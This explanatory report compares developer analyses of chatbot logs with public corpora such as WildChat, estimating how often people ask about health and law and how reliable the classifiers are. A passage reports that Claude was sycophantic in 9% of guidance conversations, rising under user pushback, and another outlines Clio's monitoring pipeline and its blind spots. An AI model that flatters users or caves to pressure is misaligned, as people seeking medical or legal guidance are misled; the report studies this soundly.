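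Newer conversations aren't necessarily more typical either, and the way they are selected can change from year to year. If health questions became more common in *sharetrawl* between 2025 and 2026, it might be because the maintainers had found more links from one chatbot. Comparing conversations from a single chatbot would avoid that problem, but users would still have chosen which conversations to share.

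For most studies of advice, replaying WildChat's questions seems the better starting point. Researchers can use shared links to find kinds of questions that WildChat lacks, then write their own versions to avoid copying anyone's story.

A new release from WildChat's makers would be better still, and the free GPT-5 chatbot mentioned in *AI Fiction in the Wild* could supply the conversations. They would be more recent than any in WildChat-4.8M and have a clearer ethical basis than shared links. They would still leave out people who connect their medical records to a chatbot, because that requires using a company's own product.

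## How do the findings compare with developers' analyses of their own logs?

Developers report that health makes up a larger share of chatbot use than HealthChat-11K suggests, but most of the gap comes from how strictly HealthChat-11K selected its conversations. Developers and outside researchers agree that the most common health requests are for general information. Developers have published very little about legal questions.

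### How a company studies conversations that its staff don't read

In a developer-internal analysis, a language model usually does the reading. Anthropic has described its system, Clio, in unusual detail (the company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights). According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, it works like this:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
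2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group. Another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups under broader categories for analysts to browse.

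Suppose a tenant in Leeds writes that her landlord wants her out by Friday because she complained about mould. Clio might summarize this as a question about eviction after a complaint and group it with similar questions under "Advise tenants on eviction". Analysts would see how large the group is, but not the city or the deadline. They also couldn't tell whether the chatbot asked where she lives, unless they had told Clio to check this in every conversation.

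To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations often wander between topics, so they are probably harder to classify. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is poor at finding rare events, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose to one person, Clio won't form a group around that conversation. It may also miss a legal problem that only a few people have, because it discards small groups.

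Anthropic staff do read some conversations. When the company uses Clio to look for abuse, it keeps small groups of conversations and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorized employees may then read conversations that the company's systems have flagged.

Microsoft and OpenAI use variations on this method. Both remove personal details. Microsoft then has a model summarize each conversation in English and analyzes only the summaries, while OpenAI has a model classify each message using a fixed list of categories. A fixed list makes it easier to compare one month with another, but topics that aren't on the list don't show up in the results.

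### Health questions on Copilot

The most detailed developer figures on health come from Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health*. Costa-Gomes and colleagues took more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, excluding business and educational accounts. About 22% came from the United States and about 45% were in English. A model sorted them by what the user wanted:

| Main purpose | Share of health conversations |
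|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic support | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle coaching | 9.0% |
| Managing a condition | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% |
| Digital tools and fitness apps | 0.4% |

Questions about symptoms and about managing a condition add up to 18.9%. Costa-Gomes and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because the model put ambiguous questions in the general information category. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin may have just started taking it. The most common topic within general information was how particular treatments work.

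Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted donated chat histories into the same categories, and roughly a third of the health conversations were about symptoms or managing a condition. Copilot's share may be lower partly because people use it at work and school. If research and paperwork were excluded, symptoms and managing a condition would make up 24% of Copilot's health conversations.

About one in seven questions about symptoms or a condition concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. For questions about emotional wellbeing, the share was about half as large.

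Personal questions, especially those about emotional wellbeing and symptoms, also made up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that most clinics are closed then. But a category's share can also grow because another category shrinks. Suppose that 20 of 100 daytime conversations are about symptoms and another 20 are about paperwork or research. If the paperwork and research conversations stop at night and nothing else changes, the share about symptoms rises from 20% to 25%.

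Device use complicates this further. People asked Copilot about health mainly on computers during the day and on phones at night, and phone users asked more personal questions at all hours.

### What OpenAI has published

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a model to classify one message from each into one of 24 categories. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages so that it could interpret a request such as "10 more". The category "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care" accounted for 5.7% of messages.

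This figure only approximates the share of messages about health, because the category includes skincare routines and a factual question about a disease could fall under "specific info" instead. No category covers law. A message from the tenant in Leeds might fall under how-to advice if she asks what to do, "specific info" if she asks how much notice the law requires, or writing if she wants a letter to her landlord.

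In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gave three figures for health care:

- More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about it.
- One in four weekly users asks about it each week.
- More than 40 million people ask about it each day.

These figures are compatible, though they look very different. A quarter of 800 million weekly users is 200 million people. If 40 million of them ask on any given day, each asks on 1.4 days a week on average. Someone who sends one question about a rash and 30 messages about a spreadsheet counts fully towards the one in four users, but adds very little to the 5% of messages.

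OpenAI also reports that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. Those hours exclude 62.5% of the day, or 73% of the week if clinics are also closed at weekends. People sleep for some of that time, so seven in ten may still be more than one would expect, but OpenAI gives no figure for other topics. Without that comparison, the figure doesn't show that people turn to ChatGPT because the doctor is unavailable, since they might ask 70% of their cooking questions outside clinic hours too.

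### Guidance and legal questions on Claude

Anthropic has come closest to measuring guidance seeking. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A model found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for objective information.

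Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Personal health guidance therefore made up about 1.6% of all the conversations:

(37,657 / 639,000) × 0.27 ≈ 0.016

Legal guidance was a separate category but not one of the four largest, so it can account for at most 11% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.65% of the total. The 1,061 legal guidance conversations in Mohseni's thesis are compatible with that maximum, since they would be 0.2% of WildChat's English conversations if Mohseni screened them all.

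The main developer data on the stakes of legal questions come from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Stanford University group for which Anthropic ran Clio on 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A model rated each task on whether its effects could be undone, who would see the result, and how much damage a mistake could do. About 24% of conversations in the legal and financial guidance category were rated high-stakes, more than in any other category. On a scale from 0 to 3, this category averaged 2.14, while personal health and lifestyle averaged 1.19, below software development at 1.37.

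The lowest rating is for reversible, private tasks that affect only the user, and health questions are usually private. The health category also includes diet and exercise, which lowers its average. The ratings therefore don't show that bad health advice matters less than a software bug. Someone who asks whether to double their dose of blood-pressure medication may have more to lose than someone who publishes a faulty app. In its own study, Anthropic lists medication doses and infant care among the high-stakes questions people ask, along with immigration and credit card debt.

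### How the findings line up

The table combines developers' figures with those from public corpora and donated histories:

| | Developers' logs | Public corpora and donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| Health, share of use | Over 5% of ChatGPT messages; 1.6% of Claude conversations seek personal health guidance | 0.9% of English WildChat conversations are in HealthChat-11K; 4.1% and 4.7% of WildChat with broader labels; 5.4–11.6% of donated histories |
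| Law, share of use | At most 0.65% of Claude conversations seek personal legal guidance | Possibly 0.2% of English WildChat conversations |
| Kinds of health request | General information is the largest category on Copilot, at 41% | General information is also the largest in all four countries with donated histories, at 28–49% |
| Personal health questions | Symptoms and conditions make up 19% of Copilot health conversations | They make up roughly a third in donated histories; HealthChat-11K doesn't separate personal from general questions |
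| Asking for others | One in seven Copilot questions about symptoms or conditions | In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's are about a dependent |
| Timing | More personal questions on Copilot at night; 70% of US ChatGPT health conversations outside clinic hours | No figures for health questions |
| Answer quality | Good reactions over four times as common as bad ones in ChatGPT; sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations | More negative than positive reactions in HealthChat-11K; 21–26% of donated health conversations high-risk |

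The rows on kinds of request agree most closely, even though the people, chatbots and years differ. The evidence on whom people ask about is harder to compare because Microsoft's one-in-seven figure covers only two kinds of question, while the Nigerian figures cover every health conversation.

The row on answer quality compares quite different measures. Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied, across all topics. By July 2025, good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. In HealthChat-11K, negative reactions outnumber positive ones. Health questions may provoke more complaints, or newer models may have pleased users more, but the two studies also define a reaction differently. User reactions also don't measure accuracy, since a user can be satisfied with an answer that gives the wrong dose.

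Anthropic came closer to measuring the quality of advice by having a model check whether Claude would disagree with users and hold its position under pressure. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users objected to what Claude had told them, the rate across all topics rose to 18%. This helps interpret HealthChat-11K's leading questions, because it suggests that a user who insists on a treatment is more likely to get agreement. But it doesn't show how often Claude agreed to a treatment that a doctor would reject.

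### Why HealthChat-11K is so far below 5%

Paruchuri and colleagues started with about two million conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 37,000 passed their first health filter and about 11,000 remained at the end:

37,000 / 2,039,785 ≈ 1.8%

11,000 / 2,039,785 ≈ 0.5%

OpenAI's 5% is almost three times the first percentage and more than nine times the second.

Language explains a small part of the gap. HealthChat-11K is English-only, so the total should exclude conversations in other languages. WildChat has 478,498 English conversations. Even if all of LMSYS-Chat-1M were in English, the total would fall to 1,478,498, and the shares would be 2.5% after the first filter and 0.7% after the last. The true shares are somewhat higher, because LMSYS-Chat-1M includes conversations in many other languages. For WildChat alone, the final share is 0.9%.

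OpenAI counts messages while HealthChat-11K counts conversations, but this can't explain much either. HealthChat-11K has about 2.3 user messages per conversation, and WildChat as a whole has 2.6, so its health share would be slightly lower if it counted messages. On ChatGPT, health conversations could be longer than others. But for 0.9% of conversations to produce 5% of messages, they would have to be almost six times as long:

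(0.05 × 0.991) / (0.95 × 0.009) ≈ 5.8

Differing definitions of a health conversation are a much better explanation for the gap. GPT-4 labelled 4.1% of Mireshghallah and colleagues' English WildChat sample as healthcare. That is 4.7 times HealthChat-11K's share of the same corpus, so the difference can't come from who used WildChat. OpenAI's 5% is only 1.2 times the 4.1%, so using a broad label nearly closes the gap.

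Differences between the users probably explain most of the remaining gap. In Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison, health was 1.4 times as common a topic among Copilot's occasional users as among WildChat's. Timing may also matter, since WildChat's first release ends in April 2024. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and most personal health questions are unrelated to work.

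It is less clear why the two WildChat figures differ by a factor of 4.7. Some of the difference was deliberate:

- HealthChat-11K excludes homework, research and professionals' questions. On Copilot, research and medical paperwork make up 21% of health conversations. Removing a similar share from WildChat would reduce the number by a factor of 1.3.
- Removing duplicates reduced it by a factor of about 1.15.
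- GPT-4 wrongly applied about 13% of its labels on average, which accounts for another factor of 1.15.

Together these explain a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of almost 3 unexplained. WildChat contains far more stories and essays than Copilot, so HealthChat-11K may have excluded many more such conversations than the Copilot figures suggest. The toxicity filter removed others. Gemini may also have discarded many genuine health questions.

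Researchers could settle this by reading 1,000 of the English WildChat conversations that the filters rejected. About 20 of the 1,000 should be genuine health questions if Gemini's mistakes explain most of the remaining gap, and almost none should be if homework and fiction explain it.

### WildChat as a test for company classifiers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their classifiers on WildChat, because staff can read its conversations without looking at their own customers' chats.

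OpenAI's team (Chatterji and colleagues) compared its model's labels with those of human readers on 149 WildChat conversations, according to a commentary on the paper's appendix. The readers agreed only moderately on the topic (kappa 0.46) and hardly at all on whether the user seemed satisfied (0.13). The finding that good reactions are four times as common as bad ones therefore depends on a judgment that the readers did not make consistently.

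Chatterji and colleagues also had the model label 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results, so anyone can compare the share it assigned to health with ChatGPT's 5.7%. Because the classifier is the same, any difference must come mainly from the users, the chatbots or the dates. This comparison would be much cleaner than the one with HealthChat-11K.

Outsiders can also run the classifier, because OpenAI has published the instructions for it along with monthly statistics called OpenAI Signals. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 conversations from Australian addresses in WildChat-4.8M. Most of these were related to work, compared with 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. The Australians may have used WildChat more for work, but the difference may also arise because Ma and colleagues counted academic activity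 as work, while OpenAI asked only about employment.

OpenAI Signals is less helpful for health. It combines health with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas under "practical guidance", so outsiders can't follow health questions from month to month. OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures to protect individual messages.

Anthropic used WildChat to prepare a 2025 study of emotional support and advice. The *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes two trial runs, after which the team revised its definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. The team then checked the final labels on 100 conversations that Claude users had chosen to share with the company. One of the published instructions has a model check whether the chatbot referred the user to an expert. Outsiders could use this instruction on WildChat,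 but they would first have to split it into separate questions, because a "yes" could mean a referral to a doctor, a lawyer, a hotline or an academic paper.

Shao and colleagues also developed their questions on WildChat. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand. Claude initially matched 56% of their labels, and they rewrote the instructions until it matched all of them. They tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to improve them, so the perfect match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Even a perfect match on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

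A classifier that works on WildChat may also fail on a company's own traffic. Anthropic (2026) found this when it let three outside groups, including the Stanford team, design studies of Claude conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude, where people do less casual and creative writing. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

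The choice of classifier can change a result considerably, even on WildChat. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of their WildChat sample as coding, while Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Claude conversations and put coding at 15–25% in all three. If the choice of classifier alone can more than double the share of a topic as easy to recognize as coding, a difference between 4% and 6% for health means little unless the same classifier produced both figures.

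Microsoft's health study used Copilot conversations rather than WildChat. Clinical scientists labelled some of the conversations that were available for human review, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the scientists agreed with the model but don't say how often. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 82% agreement when they checked the same categories, so their check is the best public evidence that a model can apply them reasonably well.

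### How far to trust the companies' numbers

Developers have more recent data than outside researchers, and their data come from the products that most people use. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, while WildChat-4.8M covers 2.6 million hashed IP addresses over more than two years.

Company samples have selection bias too. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and messages from users who were under 18, weren't logged in, or had opted out of having their messages used for training. Someone who has asked about an abortion or an arrest has a reason to delete the conversation or opt out. The most sensitive medical and legal questions may therefore be underrepresented in OpenAI's figures, as they probably are in donated histories.

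Companies also decide what to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyzes real conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* criticizes recent company reports for omitting erotic content, which is common in WildChat. However, Anthropic's 2025 study had a category for sexual roleplay.

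*AI as a Healthcare Ally* needs the most caution. OpenAI published it in the same month it introduced ChatGPT's health section, and used it to ask for clearer rules on AI medical devices for consumers. Its patient stories are all successes. In one, a woman's mother went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. It doesn't define a health care message, describe the classifier or estimate the classifier's error rate.

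Two of OpenAI's figures also seem inconsistent. OpenAI reports that Americans who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital sent more than 580,000 health care messages a week on average over four weeks in late 2025, or over 2.3 million in total. But the state figures in its table of such messages for "a sample month" total only about 555,000. The table may show weekly averages or cover a much earlier month, but outsiders can't find out which.

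Even so, the claim that health makes up more than 5% of messages is probably right. It is close to the 5.7% that Chatterji and colleagues found for a similar category, although that figure also comes from OpenAI. More importantly, the shares are at least as high in the donated histories, which researchers outside the company collected and labelled.

Anthropic's figures on sycophancy deserve some trust for a different reason. They are unflattering, and a company that wanted only good publicity would not report that its chatbot was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. However, Anthropic released the figure while announcing that its newer models did better, and outsiders can't check either claim against the conversations.

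Letting outsiders choose the questions solves part of the problem. In its trial, Anthropic could review the findings only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. It released the aggregate results, so other researchers can check the calculations. But it kept the raw conversations on its servers, and a Claude model assigned the labels. Shao and colleagues could ask how many legal conversations were high-stakes, but they couldn't read the conversations to check whether Claude's answers were legally correct.

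### A test that outsiders can run

Outside researchers could use WildChat to check Microsoft's finding about night-time questions. The records include the necessary times and locations, along with browser details that often show whether the person used a phone.

Researchers could take English conversations from American IP addresses and use the state to convert the times to local time. After removing bots, which may run all night, they would have a model label each conversation as a personal health question, a general health question or something else, without showing it the time. A person should check a random sample from both day and night, including conversations the model labelled as something else.

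The researchers should then calculate two percentages for each part of the day:

- personal questions as a share of health conversations, to match Microsoft's method
- personal questions as a share of all conversations, to see whether they really become more common or whether paperwork and homework merely decline

Researchers could test OpenAI's claim about clinic hours by comparing the share of health conversations that happen outside those hours with the share of conversations on other topics that do. If both are about 70%, people ask about health at much the same times as they ask about everything else.

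Researchers would need about 1,100 health conversations from the day and 1,100 from the night to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of personal questions. HealthChat-11K is too small, because it has only 4,185 WildChat conversations from all countries. But if 4.1% of WildChat's English conversations are about health, the full corpus has about 19,600 health conversations in English. Even if only 21.6% of those are American, the same as the US share of WildChat's IP addresses, that leaves about 4,200.

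If personal questions rise at night by both measures, Microsoft's finding would hold for different people using a different chatbot. If they don't, the reason could be that WildChat's users are unusual, or that most of them were on computers. Researchers could check the second possibility by comparing WildChat's computer users with Copilot's, since Microsoft charts computer use separately.

Researchers could also read the night-time conversations in public corpora, whereas Microsoft's staff did not read Copilot's. If a parent asks about a baby's fever at 2 a.m., the log shows whether the chatbot suggested an emergency department or told the parent to call the doctor in the morning.
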